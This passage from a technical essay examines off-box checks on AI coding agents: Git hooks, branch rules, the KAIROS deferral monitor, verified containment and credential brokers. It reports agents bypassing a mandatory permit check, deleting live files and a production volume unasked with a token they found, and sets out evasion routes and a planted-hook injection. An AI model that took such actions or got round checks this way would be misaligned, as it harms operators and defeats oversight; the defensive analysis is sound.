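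Once a commit is part of `main`, it stays part of `main`, because each update preserves the existing history. The hook lets the pointer move only if the old commit is an ancestor of the new one, so the new history contains the old one. The comparison in step 7 confirms that `main` actually pointed to that old commit. The hook also rejects deletions, so nobody can discard the history by deleting `main` through a push.

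The argument does not involve the client, because the rule depends only on the contents of the push and the state of the server.

The argument assumes that only a push can move the pointer. The server runs the pre-receive hook only when `git receive-pack` handles a push, so anyone who can log in to the server and run other commands can move `main` without triggering the hook. Git's manual accordingly recommends the update hook for access control where users can reach the server only through Git commands. Git also has a `reference-transaction` hook, which runs whenever any Git command updates a branch and can stop the update, but it does not run when a program edits the repository's files directly.

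A hook is not off-box if the agent can edit it, which can easily happen on a simple server. According to Git's *update hook example*, when a developer connects over SSH, the update script runs under that developer's account. If the account can also write to the hooks directory, an agent with the developer's SSH key may be able to edit the script that restricts it.

The invariant also allows an agent to add a commit on top of D that deletes every file in the project, so the hook will accept it. The files are still in the history, which the hook preserves, so anyone can restore them with another commit. But if the company automatically deploys whatever arrives on `main`, the empty version may reach customers before anyone restores the files.

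### Where the guarantee stops

The people who administer the server are part of the trusted computing base. On GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that a company runs for itself, a site administrator creates and removes the hooks and may let repository administrators switch them on and off. The hook script is a file in a repository on the server, and GitHub's *Creating a pre-receive hook script* tells administrators to restrict access to that repository. An agent with permission to push to it could rewrite its own check.

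A hook can also stop working without anyone attacking it. Git ignores a hook file that lacks permission to run, so if that permission is lost when the file is copied, the server accepts pushes without running the check. According to an older version of GitHub's *Creating pre-receive hooks*, the administrator has to select an option before the script's exit status can block a push. Otherwise, the script runs only as a test. The simplest safeguard is to try a forbidden push on a test repository after every configuration change and confirm that the server refuses it.

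The invariant covers one branch on one server, and every clone is a separate copy of the repository. A colleague's clone may contain what the server lost, which helps with recovery, but an agent can also send the code to another server. Git lets a user define a group of servers and push to all of them with one command. If one server's hook rejects the push, Git reports the error and continues with the rest. A company's hook may therefore reject a commit that contains an access key while the same command publishes it elsewhere.

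A pre-receive hook can search incoming files for access keys and refuse a push that contains one, which keeps the key out of the shared history that every colleague downloads. But even on the company's own server, the hook runs only after the key has crossed the network and the server has stored it, even if only in quarantine. This may be acceptable on a well-run internal server. If the server belongs to someone else, the operator should replace the key whether or not the hook refused the push.

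### What hosting services allow

A pre-receive hook needs a server whose owner lets you install scripts. GitHub Enterprise Server allows this, and GitHub's examples include hooks that block secrets, badly formatted commit messages and changes to protected files. A 2023 version of GitLab's *Git server hooks* describes a similar feature for self-managed GitLab installations.

GitHub.com, GitLab.com and Bitbucket Cloud do not run customers' own pre-receive hooks. They offer branch rules instead, which the service enforces on its servers. A rule that blocks force pushes and deletions on `main` gives the same invariant as the script above if it applies to everyone who can push. Some services let administrators bypass such rules or exempt particular accounts, so a company should not give an exempt account to an agent. Branch rules are the better choice for most teams because the service maintains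 the code and nobody has to remember whether a script has permission to run.

Branch rules are less flexible than a script, but required checks make up for part of this. A developer or agent proposes a change as a pull request, a continuous integration (CI) system runs automated tests on it, and the service refuses to merge it into `main` until they pass. These tests can take many minutes, which would be awkward in a pre-receive hook because the pusher has to wait for the hook to finish. When the tests run, the agent's commits are already on the server in another branch, so a required check protects `main` but doesn't keep secrets off the server. The agent can also weaken the check in the same change that is being tested if the check is defined in a file in the same repository and the CI system uses the pull request's version of that file.

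### A server check that tested the wrong thing

A mandatory check guarantees only what its rule tests. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from an app built with help from Claude. Meiklejohn wanted to slow his coding agents down, so he required every pull request to include a permit, a small file that described the scope and risk of the change and pointed to evidence such as passing tests. The CI system failed any pull request without a valid permit.

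Meiklejohn counted nine times that agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit. One agent pushed without a permit after reading the instructions and acknowledging the rule. Meiklejohn first responded with more emphatic instructions, then added a pre-push hook. But somebody had to install the hook in each clone, and agents had little reason to run a setup script unrelated to their task.

The local hook examined the files in the working directory, which were not always the files in the push, so some permits passed locally and then failed on the server. A pre-receive hook is less prone to this mistake because it receives the names of the exact commits. A later version of the local hook rewrote the evidence file on every push and then blocked the push because a file had changed, so no push could succeed until he removed that behaviour.

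The app still broke after the agents began filing permits. One pull request with a valid permit and passing tests added a small animation and crashed nearly every page. The tests covered the page only while it was loading, and the crash came afterwards. The failure reached users during a concert, when they wanted to use the app. Reverting the change through a pull request would have taken ten minutes, because it had to pass the permit check and the rest of the CI system. Meiklejohn could not wait that long, so he rolled back three deployments directly at Railway, the company that hosts the app.

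This is one developer's account of his own project, and he does not report how many pull requests complied without trouble. He also admits that Claude wrote most of the repairs to the gate and that he approved them. The gate was a CI check on pull requests, not a pre-receive hook. A hook with the same rule would have caught missing permits earlier, at the push, but it would also have accepted the broken animation. The change that helped came after the outage, when the project's automated browser tests began to fail whenever a page crashed.

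The rollback also exposed a gap in the gate. The gate controlled changes to the code on `main`, but anyone with the right credentials could change the running app through Railway. Meiklejohn used this route in an emergency that his gate didn't provide for, but an agent with the same credentials could have used it to change the app without a permit.

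## How can effects be checked when the target has no hook of its own?

A Git server can check every push because Git lets the server's owner install a hook. An ordinary folder on a laptop has no place for one, and most web services do not run their customers' code. An operator can still check effects on these targets by putting a monitor around the agent, so that everything the agent does must go through the monitor first. One monitor covers every target, but it has less information about each target than a hook there would.

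### Tool calls and scripts

Many monitors check only the agent's tool calls, for which the operator can write precise rules. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send the public parts of a report to Alice, once. The monitor records where each value came from. It rejects the full report, an address from anywhere but the designated directory, and a second message. It counts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses up the permission. This makes sense for an irreversible action, because an error message doesn't prove that the mail wasn't sent.

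The core of this monitor has machine-checked proofs, but they assume that each tool has only the effects the application declares for it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this assumption can fail. A tool is described as writing text to a file. Its code does so, but first it reports the call and the length of the text to a metrics module, and the description does not mention this.

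Scripts are a bigger gap. If the agent writes `cleanup.py` and runs it through the shell tool, a tool-call monitor receives one file write and one command, however many files the script deletes. The monitor could inspect the script's text first, but the script's effects also depend on what is on the disk when it runs. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore do not claim that their monitor can contain arbitrary Python code.

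A monitor around the whole agent works one level below tool calls, shell commands and scripts, which all end in the same few operations on files and network connections.

| What the agent does | What a tool-call monitor receives | What a monitor around the agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls a tool to delete `old.txt` | The tool's name and `old.txt` | The deletion of `old.txt` |
| Runs a script that deletes 500 files | The command that starts the script | 500 deletions, each with its path |
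| Calls a file-writing tool that also sends metrics to an outside server | The tool's name, the path and the text | A file write and a network request |

The last row applies only if the tool runs inside the monitored environment. If it runs on someone else's server, neither monitor can see what it does there.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted much of his live project while clearing out a test copy. The post is no longer online and nobody seems to have independently confirmed his account, but the press accounts agree on how the deletion happened.

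According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs and told it to leave the working files alone. Ten went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another folder, in this case to the live files.

The agent wrote its own Python script to remove the old copy. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a different location. A junction is not a symbolic link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the test copy, and the other 48,218 were live. The local Git repository could not be used to restore them because the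 script had also deleted the folders where Git keeps its stored files and history. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but their contents were gone.

A rule that allowed deletions only inside the test copy could easily have let this through, because every path the script used began with the name of the test folder even though the files were elsewhere. A check on paths therefore has to run after the operating system has resolved each path to an actual file.

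Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a related failure. An agent was testing a script meant to recognise folders too dangerous to delete. The test correctly flagged the developer's home directory, but its clean-up step did not depend on that result. The clean-up step reused the variable that held the directory's name, and so deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of his data from other sources.

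### How KAIROS holds an effect

Hempel and colleagues built KAIROS so that effects depend on the monitor's response. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with three routes to the outside: one to the developer's project folder, one to the network, and one that carries the developer's task in and the agent's reply back. The monitor runs on the host and handles the traffic on all three.

For files, the monitor uses an overlay, which keeps the real project folder read-only and writes every change to a separate layer on top of it. The agent sees the folder and layer merged, so its deletions and new files appear to have taken effect. Releasing the changes merges the layer into the folder, and refusing them discards the layer.

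For the network, a firewall sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host. The proxy can decrypt each request because the operator has installed its certificate in the virtual machine. It can then hold a request and return a made-up reply, called a stub, so that the agent can continue.

How long an effect can wait depends on what the agent needs from it:

| Effect | Example | While the decision is open |
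| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to a project file | Deleting a source file | The change exists only in the agent's view |
| Request whose reply only confirms success | Posting a message | The proxy keeps the request and returns a stub |
| Request whose reply the agent needs | Fetching a web page | The agent waits, because the monitor must decide before sending |

The request to delete the production volume would usually belong in the middle row, since the agent needs only a confirmation. The agent would keep tidying while the volume still existed, and its next steps might show that something still used the volume. But the volume may change while the proxy holds the request, so whoever releases the request should check the volume again before doing so.

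KAIROS can't delay a page fetch, because the agent needs the page to continue. But an agent can leak an access key by putting it in the address of the page it requests. KAIROS therefore has to allow or block such requests on the evidence available at that moment, as a simpler monitor would.

The prototype sorts web requests by their HTTP method, the word at the start of a request that tells the server what to do. It treats GET requests, which normally fetch something, as ones that cannot wait, and holds requests that change something. This rule is rough because a request to create a server changes something, but the agent may need the new server's address for its next step. With a stub, the agent can continue only until content from the stub is about to leave the virtual machine. The monitor then has to settle the held request.

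### Release, refuse or defer

When an effect reaches the monitor, the operator's policy is the first thing to decide on it. The policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data, the destinations that may receive such data, and any actions that nobody may take. The monitor works through it in this order:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source.
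3. It checks whether the destination may receive the data that the effect carries.
4. If both checks pass, it releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision.

In symbols, let G(e) be the set of values that steer effect *e*, and T the set of values the agent has received from trusted sources so far, including the developer's task if the policy trusts it. Let ℓ(e) be the sensitivity of the data in *e*, and c(e) the highest sensitivity that its destination may receive. If no rule forbids *e*, the monitor releases it at once when

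every x in G(e) matches some value in T, and ℓ(e) ≤ c(e).

A request that sends only public data to an address the developer named in the task satisfies both conditions. If the agent instead found the address in an email, the request fails the first condition, so the monitor defers it.

The monitor compares text because it cannot look inside the language model to see where a value came from. A steering value counts as trusted only if it equals a trusted value, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. The test for sensitive data is broader and matches any piece of text from a sensitive source, wherever it appears in the effect. The tests differ because missing a trusted address only defers a harmless request, while missing a secret may release it.

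A separate judge, which the paper calls the oracle, decides whether deferred effects go ahead. It can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model without tools. It receives the developer's task, the policy, the record of what the agent has done, and the origin of each value. It can release a deferred effect but cannot override a refusal. If the oracle fails or returns something unreadable, the monitor refuses the effect, so this part of the design is fail-closed.

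The agent's later work may build on a file that is still only staged, so the monitor groups the deferred effect with whatever follows it and commits or discards them together. The prototype can keep only one such group open at a time, and the agent's next state-changing request forces a decision on it, so there may be little extra time to gather evidence. After a refusal, the monitor must also notify the agent that the effect never happened, because it cannot remove the stub from the agent's memory.

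### A planted commit hook

In the paper's main example of what deferral adds, Alice asks an agent to set up a repository. The agent follows an online guide written by Eve, an attacker, which tells it to install a pre-commit hook. Many legitimate projects install such hooks, so the instruction alone does not reveal the attack.

1. The agent writes the hook file. Its contents come from Eve's guide, which the policy does not trust, so the monitor defers the write. The file exists only in the agent's view.
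2. The agent makes a commit. Git finds the hook in that view and runs it.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key over the network. The policy refuses the request.
4. The oracle now has both the untrusted file and the attempted theft as evidence, and it discards the hook. Alice's real project never contained it.

A monitor that can only allow or block has to decide at step 1. Blocking the write breaks legitimate set-ups, but allowing it leaves the hook in the repository. Even if the monitor later stops the theft, the hook will run again at the next commit, perhaps outside the virtual machine.

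The example works as described only if the operator has written a rule that forbids sending the key and the hook misbehaves during the session. Without the rule, the monitor would defer the request in step 3 instead of refusing it. If Eve's script did nothing for a week, the oracle would have little evidence beyond the text of the file.

Deferral could also have helped in the junction case, although KAIROS's prototype is not a Windows system and its evaluation includes no similar case. If the virtual machine had contained only the test copy, the deletions could not have reached the live files. If it had contained both, the monitor would have received the deletions as deletions of live files, and the overlay could have kept them provisional. The files would then have survived only if the policy had deferred or refused the deletions. A policy that trusted everything in the project folder might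 have released the deletions at once, because their paths would have matched names from a trusted source.

### What is guaranteed and what is only measured

Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which means that no effect gets out without the monitor's release, from authorization, which means that the monitor releases the right effects. They guarantee confinement in three parts:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
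- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, regardless of why it misbehaves. They follow from the design under three assumptions. The three routes must be the only ones out of the virtual machine. The company that provides the language model must not collude with the attacker, because the monitor logs traffic to that company but never blocks it. The host and the monitor must work correctly. The paper also excludes escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels (signals hidden in things like timing), attacks that only stop the system from working, and harm done by the agent's written reply to the developer.

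A monitor that released everything would satisfy all three guarantees, so confinement alone does not protect files. Protection depends on good decisions about what to release, which the paper measures but does not guarantee. The monitor identifies sensitive values by comparing text, so if a hostile agent encodes Alice's key as a different string, the monitor will not recognise it as sensitive. If the agent then sends it to a trusted address that may receive only public data, the policy will release it without consulting the oracle. The paper therefore claims authorization only against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions but does not deliberately disguise values.

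### How well the decisions hold up

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 prompt injection cases. GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the oracle. KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% without a defence to 2.7%. The 2.7% is an average over four simulated workplaces, ranging from zero in the banking and office suites to 7.9% in the travel suite. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without a defence. That difference is only a few tasks in a single run, so it is best read as no loss of usefulness.

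The same benchmark was used to test two other defences, CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, let through only 0.2% of attacks but completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks. Progent, which has a language model write rules for tool calls, let through 11.5% of attacks and completed 78.2% of tasks. Progent was at a disadvantage because its design includes having a person approve blocked actions, and no one was available to do so.

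Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of KAIROS that refuses every effect the policy cannot approve. It stopped attacks about as well as the full system but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. So the policy provides most of the security, and deferral and the oracle allow the system to complete more ordinary tasks. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of the rest.

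Two other benchmarks were harder. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do along the way. AutoDojo uses a language model as an adaptive attacker that rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Agent model | Attacks that succeed, without and with KAIROS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with KAIROS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
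| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases against KAIROS and 7.7% against Progent. The attacks that still worked on KAIROS used tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked. One who knew the oracle and its inputs could tune the text more effectively, so 8.8% is a lower bound.

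On AgentDyn, KAIROS reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those with two or more kept only 62%. The oracle's approval covers only one effect, so the monitor defers again whenever the same untrusted value reappears. This may be the design's most serious practical problem for the long sessions in which people now use coding agents.

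All of these percentages come from simulated tool calls, not from the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter converted each call into an event for the monitor. The policy could therefore use the tool's name and the role of each argument. The real monitor receives only paths, destinations and contents, so the policy can express fewer rules and has to defer more. The results are good evidence for the decision procedure, but they don't show how well it would perform on raw file operations and requests.

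When the researchers repeatedly created, wrote, saved, read and deleted small files, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per operation. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds per permitted request. Both delays are tiny compared with a language model's response time, but they add up in bulk work. At 1.9 milliseconds per file, deleting the 55,550 files in the junction case would have taken about 105 seconds longer. Calls to the oracle added further overhead, raising the number of tokens (the units of text that language models process) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

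### Proving the boundary code correct

KAIROS's guarantees assume that the monitor's code is correct. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves part of that assumption for a much simpler boundary. It uses PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, which is the software that turns a model's output into actions. The paper's version allows four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

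The proof makes no assumption about the model's behaviour. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the model appears as a procedure with no body, which may return any action the interface permits. The proof therefore holds even if the model is confused, hostile, or far more capable than any existing model.

The argument compares a simple model of a safe boundary with a detailed model of how the framework operates. Write Π(s, a, e, s′) for the statement that the rules hold when the system is in state *s*, the agent chooses action *a*, the boundary produces event *e*, and the system moves to state *s′*. Then:

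1. Dafny checks that Π holds at every step of the simple model, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two models start in matching states.
3. Whenever the models are in matching states and the detailed one takes a step, the simple one can take a matching step with the same action, and they end in matching states again.
4. If the simple model's step obeys the rules, so does the matching step of the detailed model.

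By induction, every step of the detailed model obeys the rules. If the agent requests a file outside the workspace, the boundary can only produce an event that has no effect.

The result depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every effect available to the agent to pass through the framework's interface and appear in the model as an event. If the agent can open a network connection directly from Python, the proof still holds for the interface but doesn't cover that connection. This condition is complete mediation again, and because the proof only assumes it, somebody has to enforce it by other means.

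A general shell tool may formally satisfy the condition but leave the proof nearly worthless, because Dafny can prove that the shell was a permitted tool but not that the command it ran was harmless. The cleanup script from the junction case, for example, would have counted as a single permitted action. Moon and Varshney accordingly say that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is.

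The proof also covers only a formal model of the framework, not the running Python program, although Dafny generates that program from the verified source. In a test outside the proof, the researchers gave the program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. The code that parses the AI model's output, the Dafny tools, the operating system and the hardware remain in the trusted computing base. The formal models do not cover timing or operations that run at the same time. The rules may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, if the workspace rule checked only the text of a path, a junction inside the workspace could lead a permitted read to a file outside it.

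The researchers ran into a version of this last problem. They had language models write the formal specifications, starting from a template of safety rules. In some runs the template had no field for what the program did, and the language model left the nearest field empty. A rule such as "every recorded read is inside the workspace" is true when the record is always empty, so Dafny accepted it. The specification also passed three extra checks designed to catch weak specifications.

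The two approaches complement each other because a virtual machine can block the routes that the proof assumes do not exist. Moon and Varshney recommend combining a verified framework with such isolation. For an agent with a few well-defined jobs, such as reading invoices and proposing payments, a narrow verified interface inside a virtual machine looks like the stronger design. A monitor like KAIROS suits a coding agent better, because an agent that has to write and run programs can hardly have a narrow interface. In both cases, a credential that also works from outside the boundary leaves another route to the target.

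## Who should hold the credentials for a destructive action?

An off-box verifier restrains an agent only if the agent cannot carry out the destructive action without it. For most online services, this depends on who holds the credentials. An agent that finds a token that authorizes a deletion can send the request directly to the service without going through the verifier.

Let C be the set of credentials that the provider accepts for the deletion, and R the set that the agent can read, use or obtain. The verifier binds the agent only if the two sets have nothing in common:

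C ∩ R = ∅

R includes any credential the agent could create or fetch with the ones it already has. A token that cannot delete anything but can issue new tokens may therefore break the condition.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents get today as ambient, exportable and broadly scoped bearer secrets. A bearer secret works for whoever presents it, and any program in the agent's environment can reach an ambient one. Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026) that an agent with such a secret can reveal it as well as use it.

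### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, and kept its database on the hosting platform Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Most of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He gives this order of events:

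1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, the environment PocketOS used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
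4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production volume was gone.
5. The volume's backups disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the request immediately. He adds that the token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes the previous August, but it applied only to deletions made through the web dashboard.

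The agent's reason for acting is less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause, although this one fits the order of events.

Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project environment, so Crane's further claim that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful goes too far. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. In January, Railway (2026) had itself described users creating a token and hoping they had set its permissions correctly. Crane was right that he could not limit a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. In November 2026, Railway's *Public API* still listed no ordinary API token with such a limit.

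PocketOS probably got all its data back, though only PocketOS and Railway have confirmed this. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Abdelwahab says the customer is running again "with all their data". However, Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the data from the months since the old backup as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

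Abdelwahab explains that the API call had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not specify which copy Railway restored. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover rather than irreversible, because somebody else had to step in. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

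### Which change would have stopped it?

Written instructions failed to stop the agent. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and his project's rules told it not to take destructive steps unasked. The rule the agent later quoted gave only Git commands as examples, but the model could still have ignored a broader one.

**A gate in the editor** might have prevented the deletion. The agent sent the request with `curl`, a program for web requests, so a prompt could have displayed the word `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Crane does not say whether a prompt appeared or his settings approved the command automatically. A developer who, like the agent, believed the volume belonged to staging might have approved the command.

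**A narrower token** would have prevented the deletion if it had allowed only operations on custom domains, which is what PocketOS needed it for. A token limited to the staging environment would probably also have stopped the deletion, since Railway accepts it only for requests to that environment, but the domains were presumably those of the live service. A token limited to the production environment would have suited the domain work but, as far as Railway's documentation shows, could still have deleted the production volume.

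Railway would have stopped the deletion if it had required a confirmation that the agent could not supply. Crane proposes requiring a typed volume name or an approval by text message or email. The typed name is a weak check because an agent with an account token can look it up through the same API. Email approval is no better if the agent can read the developer's mailbox.

**Backups under separate authority** would have limited PocketOS's loss to the data written since the last backup, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Before the incident, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A later Railway guide recommends logical dumps, which are separate exports of the database, to protect against losing the volume itself. The operator should store these dumps where the agent's credentials do not work.

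Railway chose to delay the effect of deletions, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Wiping a volume may still destroy data without that delay. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a support thread that a user started after replacing a database volume, the reply offered a grace period for deleted volumes but apparently none for wiped ones.

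### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service that holds credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes one for cloud infrastructure. Applied to the production volume, it would work like this:

1. The agent runs without any standing credential that can change production. It submits a request to delete one particular volume.
2. The request needs a certificate, a signed statement of the change that the agent may make. A certificate of this type is a form of action attestation.
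3. The broker verifies the certificate and compares the request with it. A certificate for the staging volume does not match a request for the production volume.
4. The broker checks that the certificate is still within its validity period, that nobody has revoked it, and that neither the policy nor the volume has changed since the approval.
5. The broker creates a short-lived credential for this change and carries out the deletion itself.
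6. It signs and stores a record of its decision or of the outcome.

In the paper's notation, this is Execute(Ω, req, Sₜ, Platform) → D | O, where Ω is the certificate, *req* is the request, and Sₜ is the system's state at time *t*. The result is either a decision record D or an outcome record O. The agent never receives authority it could reuse.

The prototype works with Amazon's cloud and with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, because both can issue temporary credentials. On Railway, a broker using ordinary API tokens would have to hold one with broad access and limit operations in its own code. A bug in that code could expose everything the token covers.

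A simpler broker gives the agent a temporary credential. The agent can then do anything the credential allows until it expires, and an injected instruction can make the agent leak it. For irreversible actions, the broker should send the request itself. The broker in *CapSeal* does this for web requests and commands on remote machines, and restricts web requests to a fixed format. It runs locally, so the operator has to isolate it from the agent.

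Whoever issues a credential, each limit on it leaves something open:

| Limit | Example | What the holder can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Staging only | Delete any staging volume |
| Resource | One volume | Delete, wipe or overwrite that volume |
| Operation | Managing domains only | Take the live site offline by removing its domain |
| Lifetime | One hour | Anything else the credential allows, for an hour |

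A short lifetime matters most for forgotten credentials. Railway describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after the domain work, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now tells agents to use the narrowest token that does the job. The access tokens from its browser-based login for third-party apps expire after one hour. But an hour is more than enough time for a deletion that takes nine seconds, so a short lifetime cannot replace the other limits.

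### The confused deputy

When a broker holds the key instead of the agent, the agent can still ask the broker to use it. Suppose the key can delete any volume, and an agent assigned to staging asks the broker to delete the production volume. If the broker checks only whether its own key permits the deletion, it will always approve the request. This makes the broker a confused deputy, because the agent can misuse the broker's authority without stealing a credential.

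The broker therefore has to decide on the basis of the requester's authority. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as part of the user's authority, which the user delegates to the agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Let U be the set of actions that the user may take, G the set that the task grant covers, and P the set that the organisation's policy permits. The broker should carry out an action *a* only if

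*a* ∈ U ∩ G ∩ P.

In the PocketOS case, the deletion was in U because the account holder was entitled to delete the volume, but it was not in G because the task concerned staging and nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway's API checked only whether the deletion was in U. It could not check G because the request contained no information about the task.

Prompt injection makes this harder, because the request comes from the right agent working for the right user. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose recording who delegated authority to whom, which shows what authority is available. They also propose recording where the agent's information came from, to determine whether the text that prompted the action was entitled to use that authority. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory, which may supply a recipient's address but cannot approve sending that person more data.

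The broker needs a reliable source for the second record. If the agent reports the reason for the deletion, an injected instruction can supply a convincing one. If the broker uses a language model to judge that reason, the attacker can try to manipulate that model as well. The broker therefore needs a separate confirmation from the user for irreversible actions.

### Keeping the agent away from the policy

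Even if every deletion has to go through the broker, the agent can still get around the broker's checks by editing the policy, switching the broker off, adding an account it controls to the list of approvers, or approving its own request. Any of these gives the agent the same power as the original token. The operator therefore has to keep the right to change the rules separate from the right to act under them.

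Railway's permissions are one example of this separation. Workspace administrators can set Guardrails, which block certain actions for ordinary members in every project. According to Railway, someone who becomes a project administrator through an access group still cannot bypass them. When PocketOS lost its volume, Guardrails covered only public domains and network proxies, so they would not have prevented the loss.

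The separation also fails if the agent's credentials let it change the Guardrails. A Railway account token carries all of its owner's API permissions, and the dashboard runs on the same API, so an agent with a workspace administrator's account token could probably change the Guardrails. It is safer to give the agent its own account without administrative rights.

An agent's request for fewer permissions creates little risk and can be approved automatically, but a request for more permissions needs a decision from outside the agent. Progent, one of the defences that Hempel and colleagues compared with KAIROS, requires approval before its policy expands.

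An operator can test this setup on paper by listing everything the agent's credentials allow. If any of those actions would give the agent a new credential or permission, the operator adds what it allows to the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. If the final list includes a deletion that doesn't go through the broker, or any change to the broker's rules, the agent has a way around the check.

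### Does the broker become the target?

The main objection to brokers is that they concentrate power. Someone who takes over a broker may be able to delete everything it manages, while a token stolen from one laptop may give access to only a few projects.

A breach at Railway in October 2026 shows the danger of storing many customers' secrets in one place, although the system involved was not a broker for agents. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in the servers that build customers' software and stole a credential meant only for build work. An internal scheduling system accepted the credential as proof of a trusted client and let the attacker read data from other builds. A credential's scope limits an attacker only if every system that receives the credential enforces that scope.

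The attacker also obtained a copy of Railway's source code. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the attacker used the code to find a configuration error and reach a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' stored variables. The attacker decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces, 1.85% of the total. Railway estimates the unauthorised use of stolen AI keys at US$740,000.

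Powerful credentials exist with or without a broker. Without one, they tend to end up in configuration files on the machines where agents work, as happened at PocketOS. A company can guard one small service more closely than every developer's laptop. It can also limit the damage from a broker takeover by running separate brokers for staging and production, and by keeping the backups under a credential that neither broker holds.

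Temporary credentials soon become useless to a thief who copies them, but they help less against an intruder who controls the broker and can keep issuing new ones. A broker therefore makes everyday accidents less likely but a rare breach worse. That seems worthwhile for a company whose agents work near production every day. A two-person firm with a single database might do as well without a broker if it keeps production tokens off the agent's machine and a backup with another provider.

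## What must an attestation of one high-stakes action contain?

An action attestation is a signed statement that someone approved one exact action under stated conditions. It must contain the complete action in a fixed encoding, a hash of that action, the approver's signature, the name of the system that will carry out the action, the policy version, the evidence behind the decision, an expiry time and a single-use number. If one of these is missing, an agent or an attacker may be able to use a genuine approval for something the approver never agreed to.

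A modified client cannot produce the approver's signature if the key is on another device, so a broker that requires this signature does not need to identify which client sent the request.

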